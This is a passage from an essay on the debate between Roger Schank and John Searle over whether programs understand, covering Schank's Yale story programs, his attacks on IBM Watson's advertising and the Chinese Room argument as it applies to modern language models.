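Schank finished by asking who understands Chinese in Searle's story. His answer was the person who wrote the rules, not the man following them or the hardware of a computer. He called the rule writer "a linguist worth hiring" who must have understood in a deep sense how the Chinese language works, and added that such a person is called an AI researcher.

The serious point behind the joke was that rules good enough to answer any question about any Chinese story would contain an enormous amount of knowledge about language. Schank thought that even Searle would have to appreciate them, and Searle did. He said he did not want "to call into question the enterprise of AI" and was all in favor of weak AI, at least as a research program. He agreed that such a program would be a great achievement requiring a great understanding of language, and was not even sure that anyone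 could write it. He denied only that running the program would amount to understanding.

The rule writer is not a very satisfactory answer to the question "who understands?", though. A linguist who can explain how Chinese works has a different kind of knowledge from a native speaker, who usually can't state the rules. The rule writer also doesn't understand the particular story that comes into the room, since he may never see it. DeJong, who wrote FRUMP, understood earthquakes and kidnappings in general, but when a report came in overnight and the program printed a correct summary, it is possible that nobody at Yale had yet understood it.

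Abelson made a different case for the machine in his own commentary, *Searle's argument is just a set of Chinese symbols*. Like Schank, he pointed out how hard it is to program a computer to simulate story understanding, and Searle said he would enthusiastically applaud such work as weak AI. But Abelson also argued that because people understand most things, such as arithmetic, very imperfectly, they "might well be humble and give the computer the benefit of the doubt" once it performs as well as they do. Searle replied that humility was no reason to credit a machine with intentionality for running a program. Abelson is right that plenty of people do long division without knowing why it works, but they still know that the figures stand for numbers of things, and Searle said the computer lacked that knowledge.

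### Whether the brain understands

Schank's point about the rule writer is close to Searle's view that a computer's symbols are about things only because programmers and users take them that way. In his response to the commentators, Searle distinguished "intrinsic" from "observer-relative" intentionality. A person who believes that it is raining has intrinsic intentionality. The German sentence "Es regnet" has observer-relative intentionality, since it means that it is raining only because people use it that way. Searle held that the intentionality of computers is also observer-relative. Both men therefore traced a story program's apparent understanding to human beings, though Schank named only the author of the rules, while Searle also counted the people who read the output.

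Schank thought the brain understood no more than the computer did. People certainly understand, he wrote, but all that goes on in "that lump of matter" is chemical reactions and electrical impulses, "just so many Chinese symbols". The philosopher Daniel Dennett had similarly said that he understood English and his brain didn't. Searle told Dennett that this was as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." Searle thought that when he understood English, his brain did the understanding, and he saw nothing odd in saying so.

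Searle argues that Schank's comparison of nerve impulses with Chinese symbols fails because a symbol needs somebody to interpret it. When light from a tree reaches the eye, it sets off nerve firings that cause the experience of seeing a tree, and nobody has to interpret the firings.

Schank's comparison also weakens his own answer. If a person can understand a story although the brain's hardware doesn't, the same might be true of a computer system, as in the systems reply. Schank instead credited the understanding to the person who wrote the rules. But nobody wrote the human brain's rules, so if understanding always belonged to whoever wrote them, people would not understand stories either.

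## Schank's later criticism of machine understanding, compared with Searle's

Schank's book *The Cognitive Computer* (1984), as Kirkus Reviews summarised it, distinguished three levels of understanding: "making sense" of the input, "cognitive understanding" and human "empathy". Schank thought the Yale programs were moving from the first level towards the second. He said that no machine would ever reach the third, though in 1980 he had left that possibility open.

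On this scale, a program can understand in one sense but not in another. Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees, but he held that computers have none.

### Learning and size

In *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Schank and Owens (1987) described several things the Yale programs could not do. They could not learn, so a program could read the same story repeatedly, treat it as new each time, and get no better at understanding it. They also could not choose the right knowledge. In one example, John needs to make a phone call, has no change, sees a diner down the block and walks in. A program that picks its script by location will predict that he will order a meal.

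In a harder story, an undercover agent follows a suspect into a hardware store. When the suspect starts looking at him nervously, the agent, who is standing next to a display of ropes, buys some rope and leaves. Readers realise that he doesn't want the rope. Schank and Owens did not know how to get a program to infer this without searching all its stored knowledge.

They proposed storing explanations as well as routines. When the racehorse Swale unexpectedly died in his stall, some people thought of Jim Fixx, a writer on jogging who had died of a heart attack, and guessed that Swale also had a hidden heart defect. Schank wanted programs to adapt old explanations in this way whenever a prediction failed, and to learn from the result.

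In his 1991 paper *Where's the AI?*, Schank made learning part of the definition of intelligence. He argued that a system that does not change with experience never looks very smart, and that by this standard nobody had yet produced any AI. He also wanted programs to scale up, to work on far more than a few chosen examples. When he arrived at Yale, a colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with a stored prototype. Schank decided that this was not AI, because extending it to recognise any word would require hundreds of thousands of prototypes. By 1991 he admitted that somebody could conceivably build a program with that many, and he wasn't sure what to call it.

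Schank scorned what he called the "magic bullet" view, the hope that a sufficiently efficient machine could connect things to each other without explicitly representing any knowledge, and that intelligence would follow without further effort. He attributed this view to venture capitalists, strangers who wrote him letters, and possibly some connectionists, researchers who worked on networks of simple brain-like units. In his experience, nothing came without effort. ATRANS, a commercial descendant of FRUMP that read only bank transfer messages, had taken about thirty man-years of work.

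Schank said in 2008 that he now thought machines as smart as people were much further off than he had once believed, according to Conscious Entities' *What's wrong with computation* (2008).

### Watson

IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, picked out one of its mistakes. The clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. A human contestant said that Eyser was missing an arm. Watson then answered "What is a leg?", which was wrong because it didn't say that the leg was missing.

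Schank concluded that Watson did not know what an oddity was, or why a gymnast without a leg would be one. That is plausible, though one answer can't establish it. He was wrong to say that Watson depended on Google, since it played without an internet connection.

Schank was angrier about IBM's advertising for Watson. In one commercial, Watson tells Bob Dylan that his songs are about time passing and love fading. Schank replied in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015), a post on his blog Education Outrage, that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer. A program that counts words would miss this, because a song can be about Vietnam without mentioning it. He also imagined telling Watson that a friend was buying a lot of sleeping pills. A person would think of suicide and suggest going to see the friend, but Watson would not. He wrote that reasoning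 requires goals, plans, an understanding of what other people believe, and past experience to draw on.

These advertisements are poor evidence about the program because people wrote the lines, as Schank knew. In *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, 2016), he went line by line through a commercial in which Watson offers to design a curriculum for each of a teacher's pupils, and he blamed IBM for making it all up. He was most upset by IBM's position, as *Adweek* reported it, that systems like Watson "understand, reason and learn", and he accused the company of lying. Forty years earlier, his own laboratory had called SAM a "story understander" on the basis of three scripts.

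Later events supported Schank's view of Watson more than IBM's. Toppo (2024), in *A Cautionary AI tale*, called Watson a "lousy tutor". *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (The Eponymous Pickle, 2021) noted that Schank reposted his 2015 criticism in February 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM was retreating from Watson in health care.

### The "fleshist"

Schank returned to Searle in a May 2016 post on Education Outrage about what IBM could possibly mean by "cognitive". He called the Chinese Room article "somewhat nasty" and assumed Searle had meant it as an attack on him. He described strong AI as the view that a computer that does smart things is thinking, and said he had never held it. He wanted to build programs that worked as the mind does, but he didn't think the machines would know what they were doing or really be intelligent. He recalled telling his AI classes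 that he was a "fleshist", someone who would believe that a person was thinking but not a machine that said the same thing.

The word "never" is hard to reconcile with the record. Schank had written in 1978 that SAM understood stories, and in 1980 he had wanted to move towards strong AI. In his introduction to a 1999 interview with Schank, *The Disrespected Student*, John Brockman wrote that Schank "takes the strong AI view", although those are Brockman's words.

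The definition also does not quite match Searle's view. Someone could deny that smart behavior proves thought and still believe that the right program would produce thought. But Schank was talking about programs that copied people, and he denied that the machines running them would know what they were doing. So by 2016 he plainly rejected the claim that a suitably programmed machine literally understands. He had been more tentative in 1980, but he did not hedge the "fleshist" remark, and he gave no argument for it.

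### What machines lack, and whether a program could supply it

Searle thought that computers lacked intentionality, and that everything else they seemed to lack followed from this. Schank thought they lacked several things, including learning, curiosity, goals and a knowledge of other people, and his list changed over the years.

Schank also used the word "intentionality", but he and Owens meant goal-directed behavior, which an oak tree has very little of and a person has a great deal of. A program that chose goals and adapted its plans to new situations would have intentionality in their sense but might have none in Searle's, because the symbols for its goals might not be about anything for the machine itself.

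Schank and Searle came closest to agreeing when Schank described one of his own later programs. It held thousands of stories that experts had told on video and offered users a story that suited what they were trying to do. People had to index each story by the points it made and the goals it described, and the computer matched the indexes. "But of course it doesn't know what it is saying," Schank wrote. Searle would have agreed, since the indexes meant something only to the people who wrote and read them.

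Schank and Owens had been more hopeful. They wrote that a machine's internal structures must stand for ideas and facts under a consistent scheme, which would allow its processes "to take on some meaning". Searle would have asked who keeps track of what the structures stand for, because if the programmer does, the machine understands no more than the man in the room.

Searle argued that no program, however good, could produce understanding by itself. Schank thought better programs could supply most of what was on his list, and that only empathy and actual thought were out of reach. In the 1980s one of his students wrote CHEF, which invented recipes by adapting old ones. Schank and Owens cited it as a program that learned from failed plans.

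Schank was arguably stricter than Searle about what can actually think. Searle held that an artificial system could think if it had the brain's causal powers, whatever it was made of. Schank's "fleshist" joke, taken literally, would rule out even that system, though he may not have meant it so strictly.

### Whether behavior is evidence

Schank published a test of his own in 2017, in FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*. He said that any person could easily answer the questions and that no computer could answer them well. Six of them, slightly shortened, were:

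| Question | What Schank thought a good answer required |
|---|---|
| You invite a friend to dinner, but he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat? Will he use a knife and fork? | Knowing that people eat what they order, and usually eat pizza with their hands |
| I am thinking of driving from Florida to New York next week. What do you think? | Knowing the person and why they are asking |
| What would you first ask Bob Dylan if you met him? | Being curious about something |
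| My friend's son wants to leave high school and learn car repair. What did I advise? | Knowing Schank's views on schools |
| I can't figure out how to grow my business. Got any ideas? | Experience of similar cases |
| Does what I am writing make sense? | Beliefs to compare the argument with |

Some of these are better tests than others. The pizza question is similar to the burnt hamburger question, because it asks about eating, which the story doesn't mention. The car repair question is not one that "any person" could answer, since a stranger wouldn't know what Schank thinks of schools. Several of the questions have no correct answer, so it is unclear what would count as passing.

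A bigger difficulty is that Schank treated Watson's bad answers as evidence that it didn't think, but the fleshist would not accept good answers as evidence that a machine did. The two positions are consistent if the test can show that something is missing but can't show that a machine thinks. That fits most of what he wrote about Watson. It fits less well with his saying that the ten questions make clear "what AI is really about", since a machine could then do everything AI is about and still not be intelligent in his view.

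Schank might have judged the machine by its methods instead. With the speech program at Yale, he had asked how it worked as well as what it did. On that view, answers from a program that reasoned as people do would count for more than answers from a fast search. But his fleshist remark rules out both kinds of program, because he made it about programs that copied people. Schank and Owens had also admitted that asking questions and observing behavior seemed to be the only useful criteria for one feature of intelligence, knowledge of one's own mind.

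Searle's position was simpler. He assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect and denied that they showed understanding. His argument didn't depend on bad answers either, and he would have denied that Watson understood even if it had won every point.

### Every program, or Watson and its advertising

Searle's argument applies equally to CHEF and Watson, because a person could carry out either program's steps without understanding them. Schank cared most about the difference between the programs. He was sure CHEF was better than the recipe program IBM was selling, because CHEF reasoned from earlier cases instead of matching keywords, but he reported no comparison of the two.

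Schank also had a practical worry that Searle didn't share. He blamed the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when funding for the field dried up, on exaggerated promises about expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human experts. He feared that people who might have worked on representing medical knowledge would believe IBM's advertising and decide the problem was already solved. More modest advertising would have addressed much of this worry. It would also have satisfied Searle, in a way, because he had no objection to a useful program that nobody claimed could understand.

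### Language models

Schank died on January 29, 2023 (Northwestern Engineering, *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The language model behind a chatbot learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, without anyone giving it a restaurant script. If it can infer that an angry customer who walked out did not eat his hamburger, it can do so because training adjusted billions of numbers to improve its predictions.

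The models of 2025 and 2026 easily answer such questions about far more situations than the Yale group could have written scripts for. They can explain why John went into the diner and why the agent bought the rope. Correct answers to Schank's published examples prove little, because those examples may well be in the training text, but the models also answer questions about new stories of the same kind.

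Chatbots can also give good answers to most of the ten questions. A chatbot asked about the drive to New York can discuss the weather and the age of the car, and ask why the person wants to drive. It can guess what Schank told the boy about car repair, because Schank published his opinions on schools for years. It can find the weak points in an essay. It will propose a question for Bob Dylan, but that does not show curiosity, by which Schank meant wanting to know the answer.

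Later developments have proved several of Schank's claims wrong. He said in 2017 that no AI was anywhere near holding the conversation about New York, which was fair at the time, but he also thought that statistics and word counts were the wrong approach. Statistical learning from text has since produced systems that can hold such a conversation and recognise why a friend's sleeping pills might be alarming. The AI winter he described in 2015 as "coming soon" did not arrive, and AI boomed instead. The "magic bullet" view he had mocked in 1991 turned out to be partly right, because language models do connect things without anybody explicitly representing the knowledge, although they require a great deal of computing and engineering.

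Schank was right that the AI was "in the size", and size turned out to matter even more than he expected. His demand for learning is harder to judge. Language models learn a lot in training, but an ordinary conversation usually leaves the underlying model unchanged. Many chatbots work around this by keeping notes on what a user has told them, but that is closer to keeping a diary than to what Schank meant by getting better with experience.

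Some of Schank's students thought his ideas would return. Kristian Hammond, who wrote CHEF, told the *New York Times* that language models "need to be steered" and that Schank's work now had the partner technology it needed to become real (Lohr 2023, in *In memoriam*). His ideas could still return, but language models have since improved greatly without scripts.

None of this affects Searle's argument on its own terms. The language models in ordinary products now come close to giving the perfect answers he imagined, but they are still programs. With enough paper and an enormous amount of time, the man in the room could do a model's arithmetic by hand and return excellent Chinese without knowing what any of it meant.

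Language models pose a problem for Schank's 1980 answer that the understanding belongs to whoever wrote the rules. Nobody writes the rules that a finished model follows. Engineers write the training procedure, and they need not know any Chinese to do so. The closest equivalent to Schank's "linguist worth hiring" is the millions of people who wrote the training text, most of whom did not know they were contributing.

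### Whether the models attach meaning to words

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* makes a strong case that language models refute Searle's claim that computers have syntax but no semantics. Unlike the man in the room, who has only rules for exchanging one shape for another, a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. Training places words with related meanings near each other, so "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The article argues that these positions do a similar job to whatever represents a word's meaning in a person's brain.

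The article answers the obvious objection that the map relates words only to other words by pointing out that many models now process images as well. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer. Such a model connects the word "apple" with apples, while SAM had no way to connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers.

Searle could reply by adding the map to his thought experiment. Suppose the rule book lists several thousand numbers beside each Chinese character. The man can now work out that two characters are close together, but he can't tell that one means "shoe" and the other "boot". If the people outside add a camera, he only gets more numbers. Searle answered the robot reply in the same way, and the argument is no stronger or weaker here. It shows that the man doesn't understand, but anyone who accepts the systems reply will again say that the question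 is whether the whole system does.

The article's proposed solution is to define understanding as processing information in broadly the way a human brain does when a person understands something. Researchers could then investigate how far a model meets the definition. According to the article, if understanding also requires conscious experience, the claim that computers lack understanding becomes impossible to test. The article adds that the 1980 paper did not make consciousness a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly states that Searle's later conclusions about consciousness do not follow directly from the original argument.

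This is a reasonable definition, and a more demanding one than DeJong's, because it covers how a system works as well as what it produces. It also suits Schank's old interest in whether programs work as people do. But Searle would not have accepted it, since he denied that any way of processing information was enough for understanding. The article therefore goes too far in calling his argument "dead". The map of meanings does, however, undermine the picture of the program as a list of arbitrary rules for swapping squiggles, and much of the argument's intuitive force comes from that picture.
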